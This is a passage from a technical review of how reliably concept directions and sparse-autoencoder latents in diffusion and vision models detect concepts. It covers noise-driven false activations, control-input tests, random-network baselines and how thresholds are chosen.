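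"Correct" should therefore mean different things in restoration and generation. In restoration, an activation is correct if the concept is in the true clean image. In generation, the finished image is the only complete image to compare against, so an activation is correct if the concept appears there. The predicted clean image shows only what is visible so far. Early in a run it is a blurry average, so the lack of a recognisable book in it is weak evidence that a book activation is wrong.

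If an activation is judged correct whenever it agrees with the finished image, a direction that causes books to appear will count as correct even if it never responds to anything book-like in the input. Agreement is enough for predicting what the image will contain, but it doesn't show that the network recognised anything.

Calibration and agreement can also differ. The sampling program above adds no fresh noise, so every run with a value of 1 at σ = 2 ends near +1, even though the calibrated probability is 0.62. A program that adds fresh noise in the right amounts at every step would reach +1 in about 62% of such runs. How reliably an activation predicts the result can therefore depend on the sampler.

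Researchers can create a restoration task from any text-to-image model by adding noise to real pictures. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, collected activations this way from PixArt, a diffusion transformer, using captioned images from the web. Their activations can be checked against the original photograph, whereas activations collected while a model generates images can only be checked against the image it goes on to produce. Error rates from the two kinds of data therefore measure different things, even for the same network and direction.

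### False detail in restored images

In restoration, false detail should change when the noise changes. Ye, Han and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Learned, Uncertainty-driven Adaptive Acquisition for Photon-Efficient Scanning Microscopy* by taking several noisy measurements of the same biological sample and denoising each one separately. The signal was identical every time, but the denoised images contained different features, all of them convincing. In one sample, a loop appeared that was absent from the reference image, an average of many measurements. The loop disappeared when the network received more measurements.

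We would expect this from the one-pixel example. Averaging 16 independent measurements with σ = 2 reduces the noise level to 0.5. At that level, noise one standard deviation above its mean no longer makes the concept look likely.

Ye and colleagues also found that two networks with different designs, trained on the same data, often produced the same false features, which suggests that noise in the measurement was responsible. This complicates the earlier idea of using two training runs to identify interference, because two networks may agree on a false activation when they receive the same misleading noise. To separate the causes, researchers can hold the clean image fixed and vary the noise. An activation that appears with only some draws of the noise is probably a guess, while one that persists across many draws needs another explanation. The microscopy results are selected examples, however,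 and don't show how often such features occur.

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling et al., 2026) proves that some of these errors are unavoidable. It describes a measurement as y = f(x) + e, where x is the true image, f is the process that degrades it, and e is noise smaller than some limit ε. The *feasible set* of y contains every realistic image that could have produced it. If two images in that set are a distance D apart, any reconstruction must be at least D/2 from one of them. Better training can't remove this minimum error, because it depends only on the measurement process and on which images count as realistic.

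Their definition of a hallucination requires a true image. A reconstruction method hallucinates a detail of size η if three conditions hold:

- The true image plus the detail would also be realistic.
- For a chosen set of noise values, the reconstructions stay within η of the image with the detail and at least η from the true one.
- At least one of those noise values produces exactly the image with the detail.

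A reconstruction can meet this definition and still fit the measurement. If it fits to within the noise limit, the degraded versions of the false image and the true image are both within ε of y, so they differ by at most 2ε. The false detail barely changes the measurement, so checking the reconstruction against the measurement won't expose it.

Iagaru and colleagues also show that two desirable properties make hallucinations inevitable. If a method always returns realistic images that fit the measurement, and its answers for one measurement vary little, it must hallucinate on at least one image in the feasible set. So must a method that gives nearly the same answer whatever the noise. In both cases, the hallucinated detail can be as large as half the greatest distance between any two images in the set. A denoiser's one-step prediction can avoid committing to a false detail by returning an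 average, but a method that has to return a realistic image must commit to specific details.

To test the theory, they shrank handwritten digits from 28 × 28 to 12 × 12 pixels and trained networks to restore them at noise levels of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. They left the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training data. The network trained without noise restored the first 100 test images almost perfectly, including the omitted digits. Hallucinations appeared at a noise level of 0.3 and became more common at 0.6. The network at 0.6 turned one 4 into a 9, and its output stayed closer to the 9 than to the 4 in all 50 further trials with different noise. Each of these outputs fitted its low-resolution input to within the noise limit.

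The missing digits probably made the errors worse, since a network trained without 4s may be biased toward 9s. But this gap alone can't explain the errors, because the noiseless network had the same gap in its training and still restored those digits. The noise mattered because it was as large as the differences between some of the shrunken digits. The nearest pairs in the dataset were 0.2 to 0.4 apart.

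The same limit also causes missed concepts. Iagaru and colleagues pasted a cyst from one brain scan into another so that the simulated MRI measurement barely changed. The cyst was missing from the network's reconstruction.

These theorems concern restored images, but part of the argument also applies to concept directions. A network's activations depend only on its inputs. If an image with a dog and an image without one lead to the same noisy input, the "dog" score is the same for both, and any cut-off gives the wrong answer for one of them. The exact bounds are harder to apply to diffusion models because they assume that noise has a maximum size. Gaussian noise has no maximum, so in principle any image could have produced any noisy input. Probabilities like those in the one-pixel example are therefore more useful than a strict feasible set.

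### What the first step reveals about the finished image

For generation, the closest study of early activations is *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025), which trained SAEs on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a U-Net model, at the first, middle and final steps of a 50-step run. Each SAE had 5,120 latents and covered one of three blocks at one timestep.

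To name the latents, Tinaz and colleagues generated images from 40,000 new prompts and recorded where each latent was active in each image. Other vision models labelled and outlined the objects in the finished images. The researchers compared each object's outline with each latent's activation map using *intersection over union* (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. When the IoU exceeded 0.5, they added the object's name to that latent's entry in a *concept dictionary*. One latent could have several names, such as "grass", "lawn" and "football field".

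Under this procedure, activations are judged against the finished image even at the first step. A first-step latent named "tree" is one whose activation overlapped with places where trees later appeared. The name does not mean that a tree was visible at that step, when the predicted clean image contained no recognisable trace of the final picture.

Tinaz and colleagues then tested whether the latents could predict layout. For 5,000 unused prompts, they looked up the names of the most active latents at each position and compared them with every noun in the prompt. They used word embeddings for this, which are vectors that place words with related meanings close together. Positions whose latent names were close to a noun formed the predicted region for that noun. At the first step, the regions predicted from the U-Net's middle block had an average IoU of about 0.26 with the objects' real outlines.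 Two regions of equal size with that IoU share about 41% of their area. The predictions improved up to the middle of the run and then levelled off.

An IoU of 0.26 is a rough forecast, and some of its accuracy may come from typical object positions rather than the particular run. The researchers supplied the nouns, so a guess that put grass at the bottom and sky at the top would also do better than chance. One result suggests that the noise itself contributes. Stable Diffusion runs its denoiser twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and uses the difference to follow the prompt more closely. Activations from the pass without the prompt also predicted the coarse layout at the first step, though less accurately. Typical positions could still explain some of that accuracy, because the prediction used the same noun lookup.

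Tinaz and colleagues also excluded nouns whose objects the vision models did not find in the finished image. Their figures therefore measure how well activations predict *where* an object will appear, given that it appears. They do not measure how often a latent predicts an object that never appears, which is the most important error for anyone who wants to trust a detection.

Activations on pure noise can forecast the layout of the finished picture because, when the sampler adds no fresh noise, the starting noise and the prompt together determine that picture. In theory, pure noise carries no information about any clean image, so an ideal denoiser would give the same prediction for every draw. Activations that forecast the layout are therefore early signs of the picture the network will produce from the noise, not detections of objects hidden in it.

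### Latents tied to a position

Some latents in the same study were active only in a particular corner of the image, or along one edge or line. The images that activated them most had no obvious subject or visual feature in common. Tinaz and colleagues found these "context-free" latents at both the first and final steps.

They suggest that the SAE's training is responsible. TopK allows a fixed number of latents to be active at each position, and leaving some unused does nothing to reduce the reconstruction error. When the SAE can't find enough meaningful concepts, it may fill the remaining places with directions that correct for position. These activations help the SAE reconstruct its input but don't represent anything in the picture.

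Dictionaries that label latents by overlap are particularly likely to mislabel position latents. A latent that is active across the lower half of every image will match the outline of a lawn in some of them and could be labeled "grass". It would then predict grass at the bottom of the picture and often be right. The DINOv2 latent for "bottom" raised the same problem, but an automatic rule could repeat thousands of times a mistake that a person might have made in reading one heatmap. Averaging each latent's activation map over unrelated images is a check that takes little compute. If the map hardly varies with the content, the label is wrong.

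### When the outcome is settled

Reading a layout from activations doesn't show that those activations help to produce it. Tinaz and colleagues tested whether they do by steering the middle block. They tried to confine an object to one quarter of the image by adding the object's concept directions inside that quarter and subtracting them elsewhere. To control style, they added a direction for "cartoon", "painting" or "sea and sand" across the whole image.

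| Stage of the run | Object in the chosen quarter (chance: 0.25) | Style moved toward the target | Change to the whole image (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.385 |
| Final | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.114 |

Steering early in denoising moved objects reliably, but trying to change the style at that stage rearranged the scene instead. By the middle of denoising, the layout had mostly settled, while the style could still change. Late steering altered only fine textures.

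The success rates for style edits overstate how well the edits worked. Similarity to the target was measured with CLIP, a model that scores how well images match text, and any increase counted as a success. Random changes would pass about half the time. The average increase in similarity was 0.021 in the middle stage and no more than 0.007 in the others, which separates the stages more clearly than the success rates do.

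The object test has a different weakness, which is that its steering strength varied along with the timing. The strength was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. Weak steering probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the middle-stage edits visibly distorted the image without moving the objects. In one example, steering toward a book in the top-left quarter turned a teacup there into a book and left the original large book where it was.

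An early "dog" activation in the lower left can help cause a dog to appear there. Halfway through denoising, the same activation may predict the dog's position more accurately, but changing it has little effect on that position.

How late in denoising an outcome can still change depends on the concept. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) started runs with a neutral prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person", and switched partway to one that added a concept, such as "old". They then used a vision-language model to check whether the concept appeared in the finished image. Across five models and about 800 combinations of concept and context, the switch had to come early for weather, season and time of day, and for unusual combinations such as a horse in a living room. Age and gender could still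 change in the middle of the run.

The deadline came earlier in the newer rectified-flow models, including FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5, than in the older diffusion models. A single boundary between "early" and "late" steps will therefore be wrong for some concepts and some models. At the same step, an activation for "winter" may already reflect a settled outcome while one for "old" does not.

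The predicted clean image also becomes informative early in recent models. *CAST* (2026) used CLIP to compare it with the prompt at every step. The match improved steeply, then levelled off after about 11% of the run in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2-dev. By then, the predicted images showed the main layout. CLIP scores for blurry early images should be read with some caution, but the decoded pictures support the same timing. The standards of the current input and the finished image therefore conflict mainly in a short opening period. This fits the agreement of only 0.409 that Baek and colleagues found in their early steps. Steering can also move an object most easily during that period.

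### One concept at different noise levels

It would be easier to judge activations at each step if a concept produced the same ones throughout a run. *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser* (Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli, 2025) studies whether this is the case in a small U-Net trained to remove noise from 64 × 64 photographs. The network received no text or labels, so any concepts it represented had to come from the images alone.

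They averaged each channel's activation over the whole image and measured how many channels carried most of the activity. Their measure for d channels is

PR = (Σ|aᵢ|)² / (d Σaᵢ²)

If m channels are equally active and the rest are inactive, PR is m/d. The network's encoder spread activity over more channels, and its middle and decoder blocks concentrated it again. For a typical image, activity in the middle block was equivalent to using roughly 20% to 30% of the 512 channels equally. Kadkhodaie and colleagues infer that noise removal begins in this block, where the network suppresses channels that carry mostly noise.

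Some of those channels responded to most images, and others to only a few, such as images of dog faces, a bird on a branch or regular grids. But when the researchers grouped images by their channel averages, the groups only partly matched object categories. One contained round objects of many kinds, and another contained both athletes and dogs on grass. Dogs fell into groups by pose rather than breed. Even when the grouping started from the labelled categories, it shifted toward overall appearance.

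A denoiser can therefore remove noise without having a clean direction for each named object. A "dog" direction fitted to such a network may also score high for athletes on grass. This is a form of co-occurrence, but it arises from what helps the network remove noise, which may have little to do with how people name objects. Training pushes text-to-image models more strongly to separate named objects, because their prompts name them.

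As noise increased, the channel averages in the middle block grew in size but kept roughly the same direction. This suggests that the mix of active channels persists under heavy noise, but it is weaker evidence for trusting a single activation, for two reasons. First, Kadkhodaie and colleagues averaged over many draws of noise for each image because individual draws varied, and varied more as the noise grew, whereas a real run has only one draw at each step. Second, the channels that respond to most images were also the largest and most stable, so they dominate a comparison of directions. A specialised channel, which is closer to a concept detector, could change a good deal without affecting the result much.

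If a concept's score rises with the noise level while the image stays the same, a cut-off chosen at a late step will produce too many detections at an early one. Near zero noise, there was almost no noise left to remove and activity in the middle block collapsed, so a low score at the end of a run in that network doesn't mean the concept is absent. Stable Diffusion seems to behave differently, since the latents that Tinaz and colleagues studied still outlined objects accurately at the final step.

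Huang and colleagues also found that the range of activations in diffusion transformers changes with the timestep. When they gave their SAE the timestep and let it rescale and shift the activations accordingly, the average squared reconstruction error on images outside the training data fell from 0.0126 to 0.0102. This shows that some of the change from step to step is a predictable adjustment of scale, which a detector could correct for, but not that the resulting latents keep the same meaning.

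In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) looked at that more directly by training one SAE for all 50 steps and four blocks of Stable Diffusion XL. For each of eight concepts, they selected the ten latents that best distinguished prompts with the concept from matched prompts without it. Choosing the latents from a different range of steps gave an average overlap of 0.735, or eight or nine of the ten latents. Changing the random seeds lowered the overlap to 0.525, or about seven of ten. A concept's activations also moved from the earliest of the four blocks toward the later ones during the run.

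A detector that reads one latent in one block may therefore miss a concept that the network still represents elsewhere. Because seeds also have an effect, latents selected from a few runs can reflect the noise in those runs as well as the concept. Researchers who want one detector for a whole run need to test it on new seeds and set its cut-off separately at each step.

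## Testing with inputs that contain no concept

To set a cut-off for each step, researchers need to know how high a direction scores when its concept is absent. They can measure this with a *control-input test*. For example, they feed the network inputs that can't contain a dog and count how often the "dog" direction scores high. Every high score is spurious by the standard of the current input, so researchers can judge it without waiting for a finished image.

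Choosing the input is difficult. Pure noise contains no dog, but it also differs from ordinary pictures in many other ways. Cutting a photograph into tiles and shuffling them preserves its colours and textures while breaking up its objects. However, a shuffled photograph of a dog still contains fur and perhaps a whole eye, so a high "dog" score may be correct. The closest comparison is between two images that differ only in the concept, such as a photograph of a dog on a lead and an edited copy in which grass replaces the dog. These pairs take more work to make, and the editing can leave traces.

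| Control input | What a high score suggests | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | The direction can activate without any picture | Whether it also misfires on real pictures |
| Shuffled tiles | The direction responds to local texture, or to the damage itself | Whether the remaining fragments count as the concept |
| Concept removed | The direction responds to the concept's companions or background | Whether the editing left a trace of the concept |

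A low score on one control doesn't rule out errors on another. A "dog" direction that scores low on noise may still score high on every image of a dog lead, and the noise test can't detect this because noise contains no leads.

### Concepts learned from noise

Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, applied the noise test to CLIP's vision transformer. They ran 1.3 million images of random noise through the network and trained a separate SAE for each of its 12 layers, using only the activations these images produced. Each SAE had 49,152 latents for activations of 768 numbers.

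To see what the latents stood for, the researchers sampled latents at random and found the 16 of 50,000 ImageNet photographs that most activated each one. They then measured the similarity of the photographs' labels using CLIP's text embeddings. If the average cosine similarity was above 0.75, they called the latent *pure*.

A large share of the sampled latents passed. In the early layers, latents mostly responded to textures and repeating patterns, and one at layer 3 responded to the last patch in each row. By layer 6 there were latents for furry dogs and cheeseburgers, and by layer 12 for elephants, cat faces and jack-o'-lanterns.

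In a stricter test, the researchers steered the network by adding a multiple of a latent's decoder column to the activations while it processed photographs that didn't normally activate that latent. They tried several strengths. A latent passed only if CLIP's top label changed to the latent's concept for all 32 photographs in a batch. Fewer latents passed this test, and most that did were in the early and middle layers.

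Suresh and colleagues conclude that CLIP imposes meaningful concepts on meaningless inputs. Their evidence is indirect, because both tests used photographs. The SAEs learned their directions from noise, but neither test compared how strongly the "elephant" latent activates on noise and on photographs of elephants. If its activation were 0.1 on noise and 2 on elephants, a cut-off between those values would remove the false activations.

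The purity test also uses only the top 0.03% of photographs. CLIP's later layers place similar pictures close together, so the pictures that score highest on even an arbitrary direction might be similar. Suresh and colleagues don't report the purity of random directions or of 16 photographs chosen at random, both of which would make the 0.75 threshold easier to interpret.

### More active latents on shuffled images

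In a second experiment, Suresh and colleagues trained SAEs on ordinary ImageNet photographs and counted how many latents were active when they shuffled tiles of the pictures. The largest change was at layer 6, where shuffling tiles of 28 × 28 pixels activated 38 more latents on average. Shuffling larger tiles, which leaves more of the picture intact, had less effect.

| Tile size in pixels | Active latents at layer 6 | Network patches crossed by a tile edge (of 49) |
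|---|---|---|
| Not shuffled | 966 | 0 |
| 112 | 974 | 13 |
| 56 | 987 | 33 |
| 28 | 1,004 | 49 |

An increase of 38 is about 4% of the original count. At the other layers, the same shuffling added at most eight latents, and at two early layers the count fell slightly.

The size of the original count is a bigger problem. When an SAE has more active latents than the activation has dimensions, it could always rebuild the same activation from fewer of them. For CLIP, 768 of the 966 active latents would be enough. The count therefore depends heavily on how the SAE divides up an activation, and 38 more active latents don't necessarily mean 38 more concepts.

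Shuffling also creates sharp boundaries that the photograph never had. This version of CLIP divides an image into patches of 32 × 32 pixels, and the edges of the shuffled tiles fall inside those patches. The last column of the table shows that the number of affected patches rises with the number of active latents. The artificial edges probably don't fully explain the increase in active latents, since the earliest layers, which mostly represent simple visual patterns, hardly changed. Researchers could check this by shuffling tiles that line up with CLIP's patches.

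The researchers found a clearer effect in Pythia-160m, a small language model. When they shuffled the words of a text, the average number of active SAE latents at layer 9 rose from 68 to 149. Both counts are far below the model's 768 dimensions, which makes them easier to interpret. But the SAEs were trained on text in its normal order, so they may use more latents to describe unfamiliar activations even if the language model isn't representing more concepts.

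Suresh and colleagues also linked activations to errors in a model's output. They had a larger language model, Gemma 2B-IT, summarise 1,006 articles, and used another model to score how far each summary departed from its source. From the latents that an article activated at layer 11, they could predict with 73% accuracy whether its summary would score above or below the median. Switching off the ten most predictive latents lowered the average error score among the worst quarter of summaries from 0.91 to 0.72. Part of that drop may come from selecting the worst summaries, since almost any change to an unusually bad summary is likely to improve it. Switching off ten random latents would show how much of the drop is due to this selection.

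### High scores from untrained networks

A direction that seems meaningful may not reflect anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with their weights replaced by random numbers.

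They scored the latents automatically. One language model wrote an explanation of each latent from examples of text that activated it. A language model then used the explanation to judge whether the marked words in a passage had really activated the latent. If the explanation is good, these judgments should be accurate.

Latents from the random networks often scored about as well as latents from the trained ones. The gap was wider for the smallest models and narrower for the largest. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a related problem by freezing part of the SAE itself at random values and training the rest. Probes using five of this SAE's latents performed only 3–8% worse than probes using a fully trained SAE.

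Random networks can score well because their inputs already have structure. Suppose an input is a sum of a few components, x = Dz, where z lists the strength of each component and D holds their directions. A layer with random weights W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the list z is the same, so an SAE may still recover it. Real layers also apply functions such as ReLU, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random networks can preserve or even strengthen this kind of structure. An untrained image network could pass on enough colour and texture for an SAE to find a convincing "grass" latent.

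Heap and colleagues also found a difference between the SAEs for trained and random networks that the automated scores didn't reflect. They measured how many different words each latent responded to. In the random networks, latents at every depth tended to respond to only one or a few words. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if they represented more abstract concepts.

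In another control, they kept the trained language model but replaced the vector for every word with fresh random noise, then trained SAEs on the resulting activations. Explanations tested on these noise inputs scored near chance. Suresh and colleagues also trained SAEs on CLIP's responses to noise, but they used photographs to interpret the latents and found many that were meaningful. That meaning may therefore come largely from the way CLIP organises real pictures.

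The steering results are some evidence that CLIP had learned the concepts. A latent that passes ranks pictures neatly, and adding its direction also makes the trained network produce the expected label, which an automated interpretability score can't establish. The test is most convincing in the early and middle layers, where many further layers process the added direction before CLIP produces a label. Near the output, pushing hard along almost any direction may produce the label of the pictures that already lie furthest along it. Without random directions as a comparison, it's hard to say how much of the success is specific to the latents.

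The overlap between SAE runs gives weaker support. Suresh and colleagues trained a second set of SAEs on noise, using different random seeds, and divided the number of concepts found by both sets by the number found by either. The overlap was 35% in the first three layers, 14% at layers 5 and 6, and 25% in the deeper layers. If both sets found the same number of concepts, about 52%, 25% and 40% of each set's concepts in those layers also appeared in the other.

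They interpret the low overlap in the middle layers as a sign that CLIP explores many possible concepts there. But both SAEs were applied to the same frozen network's response to the same kind of noise, so the difference more likely comes from the SAEs, which often learn different latents when their seeds differ. High overlap wouldn't be enough to show that CLIP learned these concepts either, since two SAEs might also have similar latents for structure that passes through an untrained network. To show that CLIP learned them, researchers would need to repeat the purity and overlap tests on a copy of CLIP with random weights.

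### Noise as a normal input

CLIP was trained on captioned pictures, so pure noise is very unlike its training data, whereas noise is a denoiser's normal input. We therefore can't use the CLIP result to estimate how often a denoiser's concept directions activate spuriously. Some activations under noise may be good predictions rather than spurious.

Even so, denoisers can be tested on inputs with no signal. *Fast Single Nitrogen-Vacancy Center Ramsey Characterization using a Physics-Informed Neural Network* (Shang and Fuchs, 2026) did this with a network that removes noise from measurements of a defect in diamond. Each measurement is a series of 200 brightness readings. Oscillations in these readings reveal nearby carbon-13 atoms, so a false oscillation could make researchers infer an atom that isn't there.

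Shang and Fuchs generated series of pure noise with the same length and scale as real measurements and ran them through the full network. They then checked that the output readings were nearly constant over time, because there was no oscillation to recover, and that the frequency spectrum had no narrow peaks. The ten randomly selected examples they show pass both checks.

Ten examples are too few to establish a low error rate. A denoiser that produced false oscillations in 26% of noise inputs would still have about a 5% chance of producing none in ten trials. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need about 300 trials with no false oscillations. The noise also has to resemble the instrument's real noise, including any slow drift, or the test may be too easy.

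The same two-part check works for a concept direction. Researchers can count how often its score crosses the cut-off on signal-free inputs, and check whether the high values in the score maps form an object-like region.

### An index of false structure

Real inputs usually contain some signal, so a test also needs to separate false structure from true. In *Deep and Sparse Denoising Benchmarks for Spectral Data Cubes of High-z Galaxies*, Lahiry, Díaz-Santos and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure for images of distant galaxies. Each data *cube* is a stack of 36 images, each showing light from gas moving at a different velocity. They simulated clean cubes, added noise, and compared two methods for removing it: a U-Net trained on simulated galaxies, and a wavelet method that needs no training and keeps only patterns that stand out from the noise.

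For each image in a cube, the procedure has four steps:

1. Outline the connected bright regions in the clean image.
2. Outline the bright regions in the denoised image in the same way.
3. Find the parts of the denoised regions that lie outside the clean ones.
4. Divide the light in those outside parts by the light in all the denoised regions.

The result is an index R between 0 and 1:

R = (light in denoised regions outside the true ones) / (light in all denoised regions)

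If R is 0.5, half of the light in the recovered structures lies where there should be none. Lahiry and colleagues flagged an image when R exceeded 0.1.

Of 2,000 test cubes, 85.2% had at least one flagged image after denoising with the U-Net, compared with 35.5% with the wavelet method. The U-Net was nonetheless much more accurate on average, reducing the typical error around the central galaxy to about 20% of its original size, while the wavelet method reduced it to 50–60%. A method with a low average error can therefore still produce false structure.

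The 85.2% figure counts a whole cube even if only one of its 36 images was flagged. If every image were equally likely to be flagged, independently of the others, a rate of 5.2% per image would produce this figure. But about 96% of the U-Net's false structures appeared at the extreme velocities, where the images contain little or no real light. A detector that checks every step of a 50-step diffusion run has the same problem, because it has 50 chances to make an error.

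The index also doesn't measure how strong the false signal is in images without the concept. These images have no true region, so any structure gives R = 1, whether it is a faint speck or a bright false galaxy. For these images, researchers should report the total amount of false signal as well as the ratio.

Researchers can adapt the index to a concept direction by replacing light with activation scores. They would outline the dog in a clean photograph, add noise, and sum the "dog" scores above the cut-off. R is then the share of that total outside the outline. Some of this share may be harmless, since attention can carry information about the dog to patches beyond its edges. The edited copy without the dog helps separate these scores from spurious ones, because any that remain in it can't be caused by the dog.

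Lahiry and colleagues also trained the U-Net three times and compared the results on six cubes. Some false galaxies appeared in the same place in all three networks, and others appeared in only one or two. Averaging several networks would weaken the inconsistent errors but not the repeated ones.

### A control test for diffusion models

A control input for a diffusion model needs the right amount of noise for its timestep. Noise level and timestep always match during training, so pure noise labelled as a late denoising step, or a clean photograph labelled as an early one, would be as unlike the denoiser's training data as noise is unlike CLIP's.

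The noise also has to be added in the compressed form that the diffusion model uses. Huang and colleagues first encode a picture into this form and then add the noise for timestep t. Encoding a picture of random pixels would instead produce a compressed picture of static.

A test of a "dog" direction could combine this method with matched pictures:

1. **Make the pairs.** Collect photographs of dogs and make a copy of each with only the dog removed. In the original, edit out something unrelated of similar size, so that both versions contain traces of editing. Add a set of unrelated photographs without dogs.
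2. **Add matched noise.** Encode each picture and add the amount of noise that the model expects at the chosen timestep. Use the same draw of noise for both members of a pair, and repeat with several draws.
3. **Fix the prompt.** Give every picture the same empty or neutral prompt. If the model uses both a pass with the prompt and a pass without it, as in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026), record which one the activations come from.
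4. **Count high scores.** At each timestep, use a cut-off chosen on other pictures and report the rate separately for pictures with the dog, their copies without it, and the unrelated photographs.
5. **Change the prompt.** Repeat the test on the dog-free pictures with a prompt that asks for a dog. Any increase comes from the text.
6. **Run the baselines.** Repeat the count with random directions, and repeat the whole procedure, including finding the direction, on a copy of the denoiser with random weights.

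Using the same noise for both members of a pair makes the comparison much more precise. With the straight-line mixture, the two noisy inputs differ by

xₜ(dog) − xₜ(no dog) = (1 − t)(x₀(dog) − x₀(no dog))

The noise cancels out when one input is subtracted from the other. At t = 0.9 the inputs differ by a tenth of the original difference between the pictures, and at t = 1 they are identical. The scores at t = 1 must then be identical too, which gives a check on the code. If they differ, something other than the picture has changed, such as the prompt or the noise.

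Suppose at t = 0.5 the direction scores high on 70% of the pictures with dogs, 25% of the copies without them, and 5% of the unrelated photographs. The gap between 70% and 25% is the effect of the dog. The gap between 25% and 5% suggests that the direction also responds to things that accompany dogs, such as leads and lawns. If all three rates were close to 25%, the score would be almost useless for detecting dogs at that step.

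Near t = 1 the three rates will converge for any direction, even a good one, because the inputs are almost entirely noise. The rate there is still a useful baseline for the start of a run. If the direction scores high on 30% of pure-noise inputs with an empty prompt, a high score at the first step is weak evidence that the user's prompt or the final image involves a dog.

The number of different pictures matters more than the number of noise draws. Adding a thousand noise draws to one photograph of a lawn gives a precise error rate for that photograph, but doesn't show how the direction responds to photographs of kitchens or streets.

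## Setting a detection rule: labels, scores and thresholds

A control-input test measures how often a direction scores high when its concept is absent. To build a detector, researchers also need to know how often it scores high when the concept is present. They can then choose a threshold that produces a tolerable number of false positives and false negatives. The accuracy of both measured rates depends on how accurately the inputs are labeled.

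### Labelling images and patches

The easiest way to label an image is by its prompt. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) built a method for stopping Stable Diffusion from drawing chosen objects and styles. They labeled an image "dog" if its prompt asked for a dog, and used 80 short prompts for each of 20 objects. Prompt labels are wrong whenever the model leaves out a requested object, as FLUX.1-Dev often did in the tests by Baek and colleagues.

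Running a classifier on the finished image avoids that problem, but classifiers make mistakes too. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) shows images that get similar classifier predictions even though the concept is much clearer to people in some than in others.

A detector that marks individual patches needs a mask that outlines the object. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) made masks with grounded SAM2, a tool that outlines whatever a text description names. They inspected 50 examples by hand for each of nine kinds of edit, and kept an example only if the relevant content had appeared in the images and the masks covered exactly that content. Of the 450 examples, 296 passed, ranging from 20 of 50 for pose changes to 47 of 50 for style changes, so unchecked masks can be much worse for some concepts than for others. Discarding the failures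 makes the labels cleaner but also makes the test easier, because the discarded images are often the ones that confuse a detector.

Using two labellers helps most when the concept is rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 images contain it, and one labeller marks 95% of those but also 1% of the other images. That gives 190 correct labels and 98 wrong ones, so about a third of the "positive" examples don't contain the concept. If a second labeller works independently with the same error rates, keeping only the images both marked leaves about 180 correct labels and one wrong one. The images on which the two disagree shouldn't count as concept-free, because about 19 of them contain the concept.

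Real labellers tend to make mistakes on the same ambiguous images, so the gain is usually smaller. For *VIGIL* (2026), a dataset of errors in generated images, two people described the errors separately and a third resolved their disagreements. A language model then matched the two sets of descriptions, and the agreement was 0.81. If each person had listed 100 errors, about 81 would have matched.

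Patches raise two further problems. Cywiński and Deja, and Surkov and colleagues, studied U-Net layers that divide the image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, so a patch at the edge of a dog is part dog and part lawn. Researchers can leave such patches out or set a minimum share of the patch that the mask has to cover. Attention can also carry information about the dog into the lawn beside it, so Goldberg and colleagues took their concept-free tokens only from images without the concept. If they had included lawn patches from images with a dog, some of the scores would have reflected a real dog, and a threshold based on them would have been too high.

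### Ranking the latents

With labels in hand, researchers need to choose what to measure. A probe or a difference of means supplies one direction, but an SAE supplies thousands of latents. Cywiński and Deja rank them with this score, where μ(i, t, D) is the average activation of latent i at timestep t over a set of examples D:

score(i, t, c) = μ(i, t, D_c) / Σⱼ μ(j, t, D_c) − μ(i, t, D_¬c) / Σⱼ μ(j, t, D_¬c)

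D_c holds the examples with concept c, and D_¬c holds those without it. Each fraction is the latent's share of all SAE activity, so the score measures how much that share grows when the concept is present. Latents with the same share in both sets score about zero. The full formula adds a tiny constant to each denominator to prevent division by zero.

The score has a weakness that appears when three latents are candidates for the label "dog". Suppose the average activations of all latents add up to 100 both with and without dogs.

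| Latent | Average with dogs | Average without dogs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.1 | 0.019 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 0.020 |

Latent C ranks first, although it is only 1.7 times as active with dogs as without them. Latent A is 20 times as active with dogs as without, and would probably make a better detector. The score subtracts one share from the other, so latents with large activations tend to rank high, including some that are often active without the concept. The score works well for making a shortlist, but researchers should still compare the shortlisted latents by their error rates.

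Cywiński and Deja needed only 1.9 latents per object on average. They tested these latents with a classifier that labels each example by its five nearest neighbours. It identified the object accurately at most timesteps, even though the activations came from the pass without the prompt. However, the classifier also did much better than chance with the same number of randomly chosen latents. Information about the object is evidently spread across many latents, so accurate classification doesn't prove that any one of them represents the object.

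Some concepts need more latents than others. Xiahou and colleagues use nearly the same score and keep every latent with at least a fifth of the top score. Suppressing a single latent removed nudity from their example image, but suppressing any one of the top five "church" latents did not remove the church. A detector that uses only one "church" latent may therefore miss churches that the network represents with other latents.

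Surkov and colleagues compute a similar score inside the object's mask. They compare two runs that start from the same noise but have prompts that differ in one respect, such as a pig instead of a bunny. This keeps most of the background out of the comparison, so a "lawn" latent is less likely to end up in the "dog" detector. A "collar" latent still could, because the collar is inside the mask.

### Why an average is a weak threshold

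Cassano and colleagues turn the chosen latents into a map of the object with a simple rule, which follows a condition in Cywiński and Deja's method. They flag a patch if at least one chosen latent i satisfies

aᵢ(patch) > μ(i, t, D)

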